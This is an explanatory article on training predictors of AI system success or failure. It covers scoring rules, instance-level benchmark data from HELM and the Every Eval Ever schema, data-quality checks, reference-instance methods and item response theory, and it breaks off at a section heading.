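# Data for training predictors of AI behaviour: benchmark results, human feedback, forecasts and incident reports

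## What a predictor of AI behaviour learns from

A predictor of AI behaviour is a model that estimates whether an AI system will succeed, fail or cause harm on a given task, usually before anyone uses the system. The subject system is the AI system that does the task, such as driving a car, answering an exam question or repairing software. The predictor takes a description of the task and of the subject system and returns a probability, without doing the task itself. Researchers often call a predictor trained on test results an assessor. An instance is a single concrete task, such as one question or one car journey. The outcome is what the predictor estimates, such as correctness, a user's approval or harm.

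People usually describe how well an AI system works with an average, such as the share of questions it answers correctly on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), but an average poorly predicts whether the system will succeed at its next task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scored 79.8% on problems from a well-known American mathematics competition. Someone who knows only that score has to predict the same chance of success on an easy problem as on a very hard one. The score poorly predicts the model's results even on other mathematics benchmarks.

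*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Moreno-Casares and colleagues, 2023) proposed making this problem its own research field. In the longer version, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, Zhou, Casares and colleagues explain the problem with self-driving cars. Six AI systems, A to F, each drive a car with the same average success, 62.5%. Before a journey starts, the passenger knows how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is. Car A's failures vary with how winding the road is, so a logistic curve (an S-shaped function that turns a number into a probability) with windingness as its only input predicts them well. The same kind of curve predicts car B's failures from fog alone. Predicting failures for cars C and D requires both features. For E and F, no simple function of windingness and fog captures the pattern, if there is one.

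The six cars look identical to a buyer who compares only their averages. But the owner of car A can drive it on straight roads and leave it at home for mountain trips, while the owner of car F takes a risk on every journey.

In its simplest form, the predictor estimates

P(outcome | instance, system, user)

which is the probability of the outcome given this instance, this system and this user. The user belongs in the formula because the same behaviour can be a success for one person and a failure for another. Zhou and colleagues imagine a passenger who asks for the shortest way home after a heavy dinner, and whom winding roads have made sick before. For that passenger a quiet detour may be the better journey. In practice many data sets hold nothing about the user, and builders then drop the term.

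The formula uses only the outcome, not the system's behaviour. Nobody can predict every turn of a self-driving car's steering wheel, since much of it depends on what other drivers do, but whether the car arrives safely is a coarser question and easier to predict. Even the outcome depends partly on chance, which no amount of data can remove.

Being predictable is also different from being good. In another of the paper's examples, a language model sends customer complaints to one of five departments. A router that is always right and a router that is always wrong are both perfectly predictable. (The paper's figure for a router that picks departments at random is harder to accept. It puts predictability at 0.20, yet anyone who answered "wrong" every time would be right in 80% of cases.)

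### The first choices

Before collecting any data, a builder first has to choose which outcome to predict, because that determines which data are useful. The obvious choices are correctness and safety, but the outcome could also be energy use, response time or working hours saved. The predictor estimates a probability if the outcome is binary. Predicting a score on a continuous scale is a regression task, for which *Beyond the high score* (2025) lists mean squared error among the suitable measures of success. Sometimes the choice of outcome takes thought. For example, a company that asks a model for a marketing speech wants wording it could not have foreseen, so it needs to predict whether the speech will keep to the outline, avoid offensive content and sell the product.

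Another choice is whether to predict single instances or averages. Predicting averages can work well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a test on 84 models in which researchers hid half of each model's known benchmark scores and predicted them from the rest. For the median model, the typical error was 7.6% of the true score. Such predictions are useful to a laboratory that wants to save on testing, but of little use to someone who wants to know how a model will answer one particular question. Predictions for single instances can be combined into an average, but recovering them from an average requires further information about the instances.

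The data a predictor can use also depends on how far ahead it has to look. A passenger wants an estimate for a journey that starts in five minutes, while a software firm may want to know how many hours an AI assistant will save over the next six months. A developer may even want a prediction about a model that does not exist yet. That model has no results to learn from, so the predictor has to rely entirely on other systems. The usual tool is a scaling law, a regular relationship between a model's error and its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it.

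Finally, the builder decides whether the predictor runs before or after the subject system answers. A content filter can read only the user's request, or it can read the reply as well. Seeing the reply makes prediction easier, particularly for safety, but it means paying to run the system first, and an agent that acts in the world may do damage before the predictor can flag it. *EarlyEval* (2026) takes a middle course, with predictors that follow an agent's run step by step and stop it once they are confident of the outcome. One model detects signs of success and another detects signs of failure, on the grounds that the two look different. Since a long run yields many more partial records than a short one, the training procedure weights the records so that every run counts equally.

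### Scoring a prediction

A single case cannot show that a 70% forecast was wrong, because the forecast allows for both success and failure. Predictors must therefore be scored over many cases, and three measures are common in this literature.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases to which the predictor gives 70%, about 70% should happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. Suppose a system succeeds 70% of the time and the predictor always answers 0.70. Its expected Brier score is

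0.7 × (0.70 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.70 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

An overconfident predictor that always answers 0.95 gets

0.7 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.00175 + 0.27075 = 0.2725.

The difference, 0.0625, is the square of the gap between 0.95 and 0.70. In general, if the true probability is p and the predictor always answers f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Overstating or understating the probability raises the expected score, so the best policy is to state the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

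Log-loss, another strictly proper score, penalises confident mistakes more heavily. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) uses it to score an online game in which players state the probability that GPT-4 will answer a given question correctly. A player who leaves every answer at 50% gets a log-loss of 0.69 and would get a Brier score of 0.25. Any serious predictor should score lower than both.

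The predictor that always outputs 0.70 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to hand over. Suppose the system succeeds on 95% of straight roads and 45% of winding ones, and the two kinds of road are equally common, so its overall success rate is 70%. A predictor that outputs 0.95 for straight roads and 0.45 for winding ones is also calibrated, but it has a better expected Brier score, about 0.15 instead of 0.21.

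AUC measures this ability to tell cases apart. It is the probability that the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calculates it as the share of all possible success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. That formula gives no credit for ties. The more common convention gives half a point, and under it the constant predictor scores 0.5 and the one that knows the road scores about 0.80. AUC cannot detect miscalibration because it depends only on the ranking, which stays the same even if every probability is halved.

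A predictor can also reach a high AUC by learning which tasks are hard. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) examines predictors that read the record of a coding agent's run and estimate whether the agent fixed the reported software issue. Of 494,109 pairs of a failed and a successful run, 99.66% compared runs on different issues. A score for the issue's difficulty, which used no information from the run, reached an AUC of 0.92. Among runs on the same issue, the predictors reached only 0.60 to 0.61, less than the 0.72 that came from knowing only which model had done the work. Difficulty is useful for deciding which issues to give to an agent, but the 0.92 would badly mislead a team that hopes to catch the occasional bad run.

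Zhou and colleagues use scores of this kind to define a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor from a chosen family can reach within a fixed budget. Under this definition, a car's predictability depends on the predictor family and the budget as well as on the car. Car C, for example, is hard to predict when the predictor may use only one feature but easy when it may use two.

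### Who predicts, and from what data

The prediction can come from people, from the subject system itself or from an external trained model. People need no data set, and they already make such predictions when they decide that a question is not worth putting to a chatbot. But their predictions are often poor. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which participants' average Brier score was about 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. Many AI systems can state their own confidence. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every language model tested was overconfident, although most ranked tasks better than chance, and that several of the leading models grew more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), reports overconfidence on all kinds of task in smaller models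 and on difficult tasks in larger ones. Self-estimates also usually cover only success and often require running the system first, and training a system to judge itself well may reduce its performance on the task. An external model avoids these problems. It can learn from the results of other systems, a builder can train one for each outcome of interest, and it can answer before the subject system starts. In a navigation contest for AI agents, for example, a model that used three facts about each task and the agent's identity got a Brier score of 0.154, against 0.248 for extrapolating the overall average. An external model does need data, mostly instance-level results, which are records of how one system did on one instance.

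In 2023, Zhou and colleagues listed the choice of data among the field's open problems. They asked what to collect for training and testing predictors, and how to combine human feedback, predictions from different actors, results from other systems, incident databases and annotations of the tasks. The 2026 version still lists the question as open. It is difficult partly because these sources record different things.

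| Source | A typical record | What it captures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | One system's answer to one test question, with a mark | Correctness on tasks that the benchmark's makers chose | Whether users bring similar tasks |
| Human feedback | A user's rating of an answer, or a choice between two answers | Approval | Whether the answer was correct |
| Forecasts | A probability that a person or a model stated in advance | Expectation | What happened afterwards |
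| Incident databases | A report of an event in which an AI system had a part in harm or near harm | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | How often people used the system without harm |

If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a common medicine in confident, friendly prose, a benchmark that includes the question would record a failure, but the user might well give the answer a thumbs up. A forecaster asked beforehand might have put the chance of a correct answer at 90%. An incident database would have no record of the error unless somebody took the dose, was harmed, connected the harm with the chatbot and filed a report.

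The four kinds of record play different roles in training a predictor. Benchmarks and human feedback both supply outcomes, but benchmarks record correctness and feedback records approval. If a builder treats them as the same outcome, the predictor will estimate an unknown mix of the two. A forecast is someone else's estimate of the probability the predictor is meant to estimate, so it can be used as an input or as a competing prediction. Incident reports describe outcomes, but almost only bad ones, so they cannot give a probability of harm without a count of the uses that went well.

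## Collecting benchmark results from other systems

A predictor for individual tasks learns from examples that pair a task with the outcome when a system tried it, and an average score doesn't contain these pairs. If a model answers 7 of 10 questions correctly, the average doesn't show which three it got wrong, because 120 different patterns of right and wrong answers give the same 70%.

An average also depends on which instances the testers chose. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a policy article in *Science*, gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The same system would have scored much higher if the testers had used only light-skinned faces.

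The article called on researchers to publish every system's result on every instance, along with the instances' labels and annotated features. Even results without annotations are useful, because other researchers can extract features later if they can obtain the test questions. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Cleaning and documenting the data takes work that earns little credit, and some researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish follow-up findings first.

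Jiang and colleagues (2026) renewed the call in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. "Item" is the term for an instance in the science of testing people. They want each record to contain the question, the test conditions, the model's response and the score. A predictor needs the question as its input and the score as its label. The test conditions show whether two scores are comparable, and the response lets a builder re-mark the answer if the first marking was wrong.

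The OpenEval repository holds 10.7 million responses from 444 models to about 160,000 items. If every model had answered every item once, there would be about 71 million responses, so at most about 15% of the model-item pairs have one. Some of the data sets cover 252 models and others only 11.

### HELM

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) was an early source of instance-level results, and Burnell and colleagues praised it as an example to follow. It is an evaluation harness, software that gives a model benchmark questions and scores its answers. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released it in November 2022. In HELM, a scenario is a set of instances with reference answers, such as questions from a medical exam, and a metric is a rule for scoring the responses. The original benchmark, now called HELM Classic, covered accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness,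 bias, toxicity and efficiency. It ran tests three times with different worked examples in the prompt and altered the questions to see whether the model still answered correctly.

All this was expensive. In December 2023, Liang, Mai and colleagues introduced *HELM Lite*, a cheaper benchmark with nine scenarios, at most 1,000 instances in each, and about 30 models. It used one run instead of three and left out the altered questions. It also stopped measuring calibration, because the probabilities from many newer models were no longer available. Anyone can browse the prompts and responses on the project's website, and researchers have since trained predictors on these records.

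HELM Lite is strict about format. A model that gives the right answer in a chatty sentence may get no credit, and GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4 because it followed the instructions less well. "Correct" in these records therefore means correct and in the required form. That is the right measure for a builder whose software will parse the answers, but it understates success for people who read the answers themselves.

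HELM has kept growing. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) released all prompts and responses for a full run of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. HELM Lite had used only five of them. A later Stanford CRFM leaderboard for Arabic includes a version of Qwen3 from July 2025, so the project was still testing new models after that date. However, the first release of HELM Lite covers older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so a predictor trained on it alone has to extrapolate across several generations of models to predict recent ones.

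### A common format

Other harnesses store their results in other formats, and many results appear only in papers or on leaderboards. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, June 2026) provides a common schema for all these results, a public repository, and converters for the harnesses HELM, Inspect AI and lm-evaluation-harness. The invented record below follows this schema, with the field names in plain words.

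| Block | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Origin | A new test run, not copied from a paper |
| | Evaluator | Independent of the model's developer |
| | Harness | lm-evaluation-harness, version 0.4.9 |
| | Date of the test | 3 March 2026 |
| Model and access | Model | examplelab/alpha-7b |
| | Access | Run locally with vLLM, version 0.6.0 |
| Generation settings | Temperature | 0 |
| | Maximum length | 5 tokens |
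| | Worked examples in the prompt | 5 |
| Metric | Rule | Exact match with the correct letter |
| | Scale | 0 or 1, higher is better |
| Instance | Identifier | astronomy-0042, and a hash of the question and reference answer |
| | Question | Which planet is closest to the Sun? A. Venus B. Mercury C. Mars D. Earth |
| | Reference answer | B |
| | Response | B |
| | Extracted answer | B, taken from the whole response |
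| | Score | 1 (correct) |
| | Error | None |

The source block identifies who ran the test, since a developer has more reason than an outsider to make a model look good. It also separates new runs from numbers copied from a paper or leaderboard.

The model block records which system the testers used and whether they accessed it through a company's online service or ran it on their own machines with software such as vLLM. The same model can give different answers through different services.

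The generation settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable word. If nobody reported a setting, the contributor leaves the field empty instead of guessing the default.

The metric block gives the direction, type and range of the score. A score of 0.31 may be good on a measure of toxicity, where lower is better, and poor on a coding test.

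The instance data sit in a separate, optional file with one line per instance, which can be a single answer, a conversation, or an agent's run with all its tool calls. The schema only partly supports human preference data. The hash in the example is a short code computed from the text, so it changes whenever the text changes.

The schema requires neither a temperature nor instance data, so a record can pass the repository's automatic check without them. Batzner and colleagues made both optional because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results.

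The repository covers 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 formats, with more than 200,000 aggregate results. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the tests with a mid-priced model would cost about $221,000, assuming each benchmark has 1,000 short questions. The model count is somewhat inflated, because the list of the most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" and includes "Human" as a model.

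The platform or service that ran the model is unknown or missing in 98% of rows. When each of the 31 formats is weighted equally, the platform is given for an average of 27% of rows and the temperature for 23%. Platform reporting looks better by this measure because the largest sources are among the worst at reporting it.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 public results from the same repository. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

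### Why results with the same name differ

LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, scored 63.7% on MMLU in one evaluation and 48.8% in another. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the harnesses, the programs that run the benchmark and score the answers. The MMLU creators' code compares only the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as its answer. HELM, another harness, requires the model to write the right letter. If the right answer is A, and the model gives A a higher probability than B, C or D but would most probably write "Zygote", the original code awards a point and HELM does not. The January 2023 version of lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it. The wording of the prompts also differed slightly.

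| Model | HELM | Original code | lm-evaluation-harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

No fixed correction can make the two sets of scores comparable, because the third method lowered LLaMA's score by 15 points compared with HELM but raised GPT-NeoX's by almost 8. It also put Falcon ahead of LLaMA. Contributors later changed lm-evaluation-harness to match the original code, so a record needs to include the version of the harness as well as its name.

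Sometimes the metric itself is ambiguous. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. To calculate it, a tester adds up the model's log-loss over the whole text, divides by the length and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp(total loss / length)

Some programs measure length in words and others in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text, although the total loss is the same. For OPT-6.7B, the figures are 10.86 and 12.29. Converting one into the other requires the number of tokens per word, which works out from these figures to about 1.28 for Llama-2-7B and 1.05 for OPT-6.7B.

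Even a careful rerun with the same harness can give different results. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) and compared the scores on each instance with HELM's published records.

The comparison failed on Entity-Matching, a benchmark about whether two product listings describe the same product. Both sides had 1,000 examples with the same identification numbers, but none of the examples matched. A newer version of pandas, a library for handling data tables, had put the rows in a different order, so the same random seed picked different products. Joining the records by identification number would have attached the scores to the wrong questions.

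On a test of logical reasoning, HELM's published answers from Pythia were empty and scored zero. Each answer had begun with a line break, which the settings treated as the signal to stop, so the software cut off everything that followed. In a rerun, the answers were not empty, and some were correct. A predictor trained on the published zeros would underestimate the model because of a fault in the setup.

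The converter for lm-evaluation-harness can introduce a similar error. When it finds no numeric score for an instance, it writes a score of 0 and marks the answer as incorrect. It also saves the original scoring data, so a builder can check whether a zero is a real failure or a missing value.

### Answers that vary by chance

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the published and repeated scores agreed in about 92% of cases for all three models. The test runs at temperature 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a system succeeds on an instance with probability p, two independent runs agree with probability

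p² + (1 − p)²

because they agree when both succeed or both fail. At p = 0.9 that is 82%, and at p = 0.5 it is 50%. Disagreement between two such records therefore doesn't mean that either is wrong.

A single run gives the predictor a label of 0 or 1 even when the true probability is 0.5. The share of successes over 20 runs is a much better label, with a standard error of about 0.11. The builder should store the numbers of successes and runs, so that the training procedure can give more weight to instances with more runs. Twenty answers to one question still cover only one question, so the builder must not count them as twenty tasks.

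The stated number of runs may also be wrong. HELM's settings for WikiFact specified five answers per question, but the published files contained only one. The rerun stored all five.

### Contamination and faulty questions

Contamination means the test questions were in the subject system's training data. Its correct answers may then come from memory, and a predictor trained on them will overestimate the system's accuracy on new questions. The same question can be contaminated for one system and new to another, so each warning has to specify both the system and the question.

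Contamination is hard to prove from outside. If a question was public before the developer collected the training data, the system could have seen it, but that is only grounds for suspicion. It is better evidence if the developer discloses the overlap, or if the system does much better on public questions than on secret ones of similar difficulty. Average scores help little because they don't show how much of a gain is real progress. For example, Jiang and colleagues point out that newer models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than older models had on MMLU, although MMLU-Pro's designers meant it to be harder.

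Publishing instance-level results could make contamination worse by putting more test material online. Jiang and colleagues reply that a standard format makes it easier for developers to filter known questions out of their training data. They also suggest keeping some questions secret, restricting access to registered researchers, or delaying publication. These precautions are sensible, though, as Jiang and colleagues concede, nobody has yet shown how well they work. Developers can also train on published questions instead of filtering them out, so anyone building a predictor still needs some private questions for the final test.

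Some benchmark questions are broken. If the answer key names the wrong option, for example, strong models get no credit for choosing the correct answer, while weak models that guess are sometimes marked correct. Jiang and colleagues look for this pattern by correlating models' scores on each question with their total scores on all the others. They applied the method to 66 models and 567 MMLU questions. The correlation was 0.84 on one good question, but near zero or negative on two other questions. MMLU-Pro had fewer such questions, but some remained even after expert review. The results barely depended on which models were in the sample, which is reassuring, although many models share training data and may share mistakes.

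A question with a low correlation may not be broken. It may test an unusual skill, or almost every model may get it right, so someone has to read it before it is deleted. Automatic deletion would also remove cases in which stronger systems really do worse, which are especially important training data for a predictor.

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even when its questions are sound. One task in bAbI, an older reasoning benchmark, asks for simple deductions about which animal is afraid of which. Jiang and colleagues grouped its 1,000 questions by how models performed on them, and the groups closely matched the correct answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models' success seems to have depended partly on which animal they tended to name. A predictor could predict bAbI results well by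 learning these tendencies, but they would not help it predict results on other reasoning tasks.

### What public data over-represent

Public results show what researchers like to test, which may differ greatly from what people use AI for. In the Every Eval Ever repository, 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers. Papers mostly report averages, so most of these runs are unlikely to help predict results on single tasks. GPT-4o has 4,443 runs, while GPT-5 has 452. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems, excluding the human baseline.

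The most common benchmarks are also narrow. Six of the top seven, each with about 4,600 runs, are the six tests on a single Hugging Face leaderboard, which cover science questions, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. There is much less data on tasks involving images or groups of agents. A predictor trained on this mixture learns largely from exam-style tests of a few well-known models. Developers can limit how many records each model and benchmark contributes, but reweighting cannot add data on tasks that nobody tested.

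### Accepting, flagging or excluding a record

If a builder excluded every record with a missing setting, almost nothing would remain. It is better to accept complete records, exclude those whose outcome is wrong or unknowable, and keep the rest with a flag that describes the problem. The checks can run in this order:

1. Look for one identifiable system, one identifiable question and one outcome. Exclude averages from the training data for single tasks, but keep them for predicting averages.
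2. Compare the text of the question with the benchmark's own copy. Exclude the record if only the identification number matches.
3. Read the response and the error field. Exclude empty responses caused by the setup, zeros that stand for missing scores, and failures of the network. Keep refusals if a refusal would count as a failure for the user.
4. Check the harness, its version, the prompt and the metric. If they differ from the rest of the data, mark the stored responses again with one common rule. If that is impossible, treat the score as a separate outcome. Flag the record if the method is unknown.
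5. Inspect questions with a low or negative correlation. Correct a wrong answer key and mark every system's answer again. If a question has no defensible answer, exclude it for all systems.
6. Compare the question's publication date with the system's training data. Flag possible contamination, and exclude the pair if the developer has confirmed it.
7. Combine repeated runs under the same settings into a count of successes and attempts. Flag single runs at a temperature above 0, or at an unknown temperature.

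The builder should apply each rule to both successes and failures. Investigating only suspicious failures will remove many false failures but leave the false successes in place, which makes systems look more reliable than they are.

Flagged records can go into the training set, but the test set should contain only accepted records. The builder can train the predictor once with the flagged records and once without, and keep those records if they improve the predictor's Brier score on that test set.

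## Predicting a new system from the results of earlier ones

The simplest predictor covers one subject system. A builder takes a few thousand instances with known outcomes for that system, turns each prompt into numbers, and trains a classifier to separate successes from failures. The numbers can record simple features, such as the prompt's length or whether it contains a digit. They can also be an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

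*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) showed that the classifier can be tiny compared with the models it predicts. The models' task was data wrangling, which means putting messy data into a standard format, such as rewriting a column of dates in one style. Each prompt contained up to ten solved examples and one new case. A single classifier covered all 26 models, which were four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and 22 Google models. Its inputs included each model's identity and size, but its only information about the text was 54 yes-or-no features for each string, such as whether the string contained an @ sign or began with a digit. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100.

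On GPT-3, the predictor's Brier score ranged from 0.125 for the largest model to 0.144 for the smallest. GPT-3's own confidence (the probability it gave to its answer) scored better, between 0.096 and 0.122, but it is only available after GPT-3 has run. Most of the gap came from miscalibration, which Zhou and colleagues found added 0.024 to the predictor's score and 0.005 to the score for GPT-3's confidence. The rest of the score was 0.111 for the predictor and 0.105 for GPT-3's confidence. Recalibrating the predictor on held-out results could therefore remove much of the difference.

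Some of the predictor's skill came from knowing the number of examples. The largest GPT-3 solved 56% of tasks after one example and almost 90% after ten. Judging by the spread of accuracies in the paper, a predictor that knew only the number of examples would get a Brier score of about 0.15 on the largest model, if all numbers of examples were equally common. That is not much worse than the actual predictor's 0.125.

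The team then simulated saving money by not running GPT-3 on any task to which the predictor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This rule skipped 5,340 tasks. It avoided 46% of all failures and lost 226 of 13,707 correct answers, or 1.6%. However, GPT-3 would have succeeded on 4.2% of the skipped tasks, so the predictor was too confident that they would fail. That error hardly matters to a firm trying to cut its computing costs, but it would matter a great deal if the rare event were an accident.

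When the team left out both the model's identity and its size, the Brier score rose from about 0.13 to 0.17. A predictor for several systems needs some description of each one. But a model's identity doesn't help if the model wasn't in the training data, and many companies don't publish their models' sizes.

### Describing a system by its results on reference instances

A builder could train a fresh predictor for every new model, but each one would need thousands of new test results. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, avoid most of this cost. They describe each system by its results on reference instances, a small fixed set of tasks that every system attempts. The procedure has six steps:

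1. Collect the results of earlier systems on a large set of instances.
2. Choose about 100 of these as the reference instances.
3. Describe each earlier system by its list of successes and failures on them, such as 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on.
4. Train one predictor on every pair of an earlier system and an instance. The input joins the system's list with the features of the instance, and the label is whether that system succeeded.
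5. Test the new system on the reference instances only.
6. For any new task, give the predictor the new system's list and the features of the task.

The predictor uses only the text of the new task's prompt, so it works even if nobody knows the right answer. Several of the best versions used the task's similarity to each reference instance as its features. If a new model failed the reference instances on long multiplication, the predictor can lower its estimate of the model's chance of success on a task that closely resembles them.

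Pacchiardi and colleagues tried this on two collections. They took the results of 30 models on 4,285 instances from HELM Lite, with each answer marked right or wrong. They also assembled KindsOfReasoning, which combines 22 existing data sets on logic, causation, arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning. They ran its 37,529 instances on 14 OpenAI models, the latest of which was a GPT-4 version from January 2024.

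The test systems were deliberately unlike the training systems. For HELM Lite, the predictor was trained on 18 models, and another four were used to choose its settings. The eight test models all came from Anthropic and Meta, and neither company had models in the other two groups. For KindsOfReasoning, the test systems were the four versions of GPT-4, and all the models used to build the predictor were weaker.

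The instances were split in two ways. In the in-distribution test, the researchers shuffled all instances and set some aside at random. In the out-of-distribution tests, they set aside whole kinds of task, such as arithmetic or legal questions, so that the predictor had never seen anything of that kind. They compared four predictors:

| Predictor | Results it uses from the new system | Results it uses from earlier systems |
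|---|---|---|
| Specific | Thousands (3,000 for HELM Lite, 26,270 for KindsOfReasoning, in the random split) | None |
| Generic | 100 reference instances | All training results |
| Reference only | 100 reference instances | None, except to choose settings |
| Pooled | None | All training results, as if from one system |

The specific predictor always had the highest AUC in distribution, but the generic predictor was only slightly behind. The generic predictor matched or beat the reference-only and pooled predictors in almost every case. For familiar kinds of task, results from other systems can therefore replace most of the testing of a new system.

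The choice of reference instances made little difference. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried six methods for selecting representative instances, based on their text, which models had solved them, or their estimated demands. Random sets did about as well. The benefit of adding more instances levelled off at around 100, and in a check with a single selection method it peaked at about 30 on the validation data. Someone building a predictor can reasonably start with a random set.

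Performance generally fell out of distribution. At least one of the two simpler baselines beat the generic predictor on four of the seven splits. Even the specific predictor, which was trained on thousands of the new model's own results, did poorly on some splits. With random reference instances, the AUC on arithmetic dropped below 0.4 in some cases, which is worse than guessing.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest two reasons why predictors do poorly on unfamiliar tasks. One is that language models may be inherently hard to predict there because their answers are partly random. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since the researchers ran the models at temperature 0, where little randomness remains. The other is that embeddings of the prompt don't capture what makes a task hard. In-distribution scores may also overstate how well the predictors work. When 22 data sets are shuffled together,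 a predictor can get a good AUC by identifying which data set a question comes from and using the models' usual success rate on it, which is impossible for a data set it has never seen. Features that describe a task's demands directly, such as demand levels, may carry over better.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) describes each system with a single number, its ability, and each instance with another, its difficulty. Psychologists developed it for exams, where different students may sit different papers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of success is

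P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If a system has ability 1.5 and a question has difficulty 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. The same system has a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 1.5 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.5. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change it. Researchers therefore fix the scale, for example by setting the average ability to zero.

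Item response theory (IRT) software estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty by finding the values that best fit a table of successes and failures, even if the table has gaps. Suppose one model got 60% on one set of questions and another got 80% on a second set. IRT may still give the first model the higher ability if other models did much worse on the first set than on the second.

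Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, fitted the Rasch model to results from HELM. The later version covers 22 benchmarks and 183 models. They hid a random fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest, with an average AUC of 0.83. This was a fairly easy test, because the remaining answers included the same model's answers to other questions and other models' answers to the same question. Giving each model a separate ability for each benchmark raised the AUC to 0.87.

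Truong and colleagues also estimated a model's ability from 50 questions and predicted its results on 50 others. The Rasch model reached an AUC of 0.78, while the model's average score reached only 0.50. They conclude that IRT generalises, unlike averages. But an average can't rank any one model's questions, while the Rasch model ranks them only by difficulty, estimated from other systems' results. The experiment therefore shows that difficulty carries over from one system to another. It reveals little about how well 50 questions measure ability, which a Brier score would test better.

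#### Choosing questions

IRT can also reduce the number of questions a new system has to answer. The tinyBenchmarks method uses IRT to select a representative subset of a benchmark. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) reports that tinyBenchmarks predicts the score on the whole benchmark to within 2% from 100 examples, about 1% of the original number.

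Adaptive testing picks each question based on the system's previous answers. A question that the system will almost certainly get right provides little information about its ability. The most informative question has the largest value of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success, so the tester looks for questions with p near 50%. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, adaptive testing needed on average 53% fewer questions than random selection to reach the same reliability. The simulated test-takers followed the Rasch model exactly, which favours the method, but Truong and colleagues also found a clear advantage on a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they had left out when estimating the questions' difficulties. HELM now includes adaptive testing.

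Being able to retest a system with little effort is valuable because a system can change while its name stays almost the same. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, Truong and colleagues estimated abilities of 0.79, 0.99, 0.02 and −0.63 for GPT-3.5 versions 0301, 0613, 1106 and 0125. On a question of difficulty 0, these estimates give version 0613 a 73% chance of answering safely and version 0125 a 35% chance. A predictor that treated these two versions as one system would make large errors on both.

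#### Limits of a single ability

With one ability per system, the Rasch model assumes that the more able of two systems has the better chance on every question. It can't represent one car that struggles on winding roads and another that struggles in fog. It also predicts almost no success for a weak system on a hard multiple-choice question, although guessing among four options gives 25%. A more complex version adds a guessing parameter, g:

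P(success) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−d(ability − difficulty)))

Here d, the discrimination, controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. With g = 0.25, d = 1 and a difficulty 3 points above the system's ability, the chance of success is 29%, compared with 5% under the Rasch model. But the extra parameters didn't improve predictions in Truong and colleagues' data, probably because the data included too few models to estimate those parameters well.

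### Tasks that no system has tried

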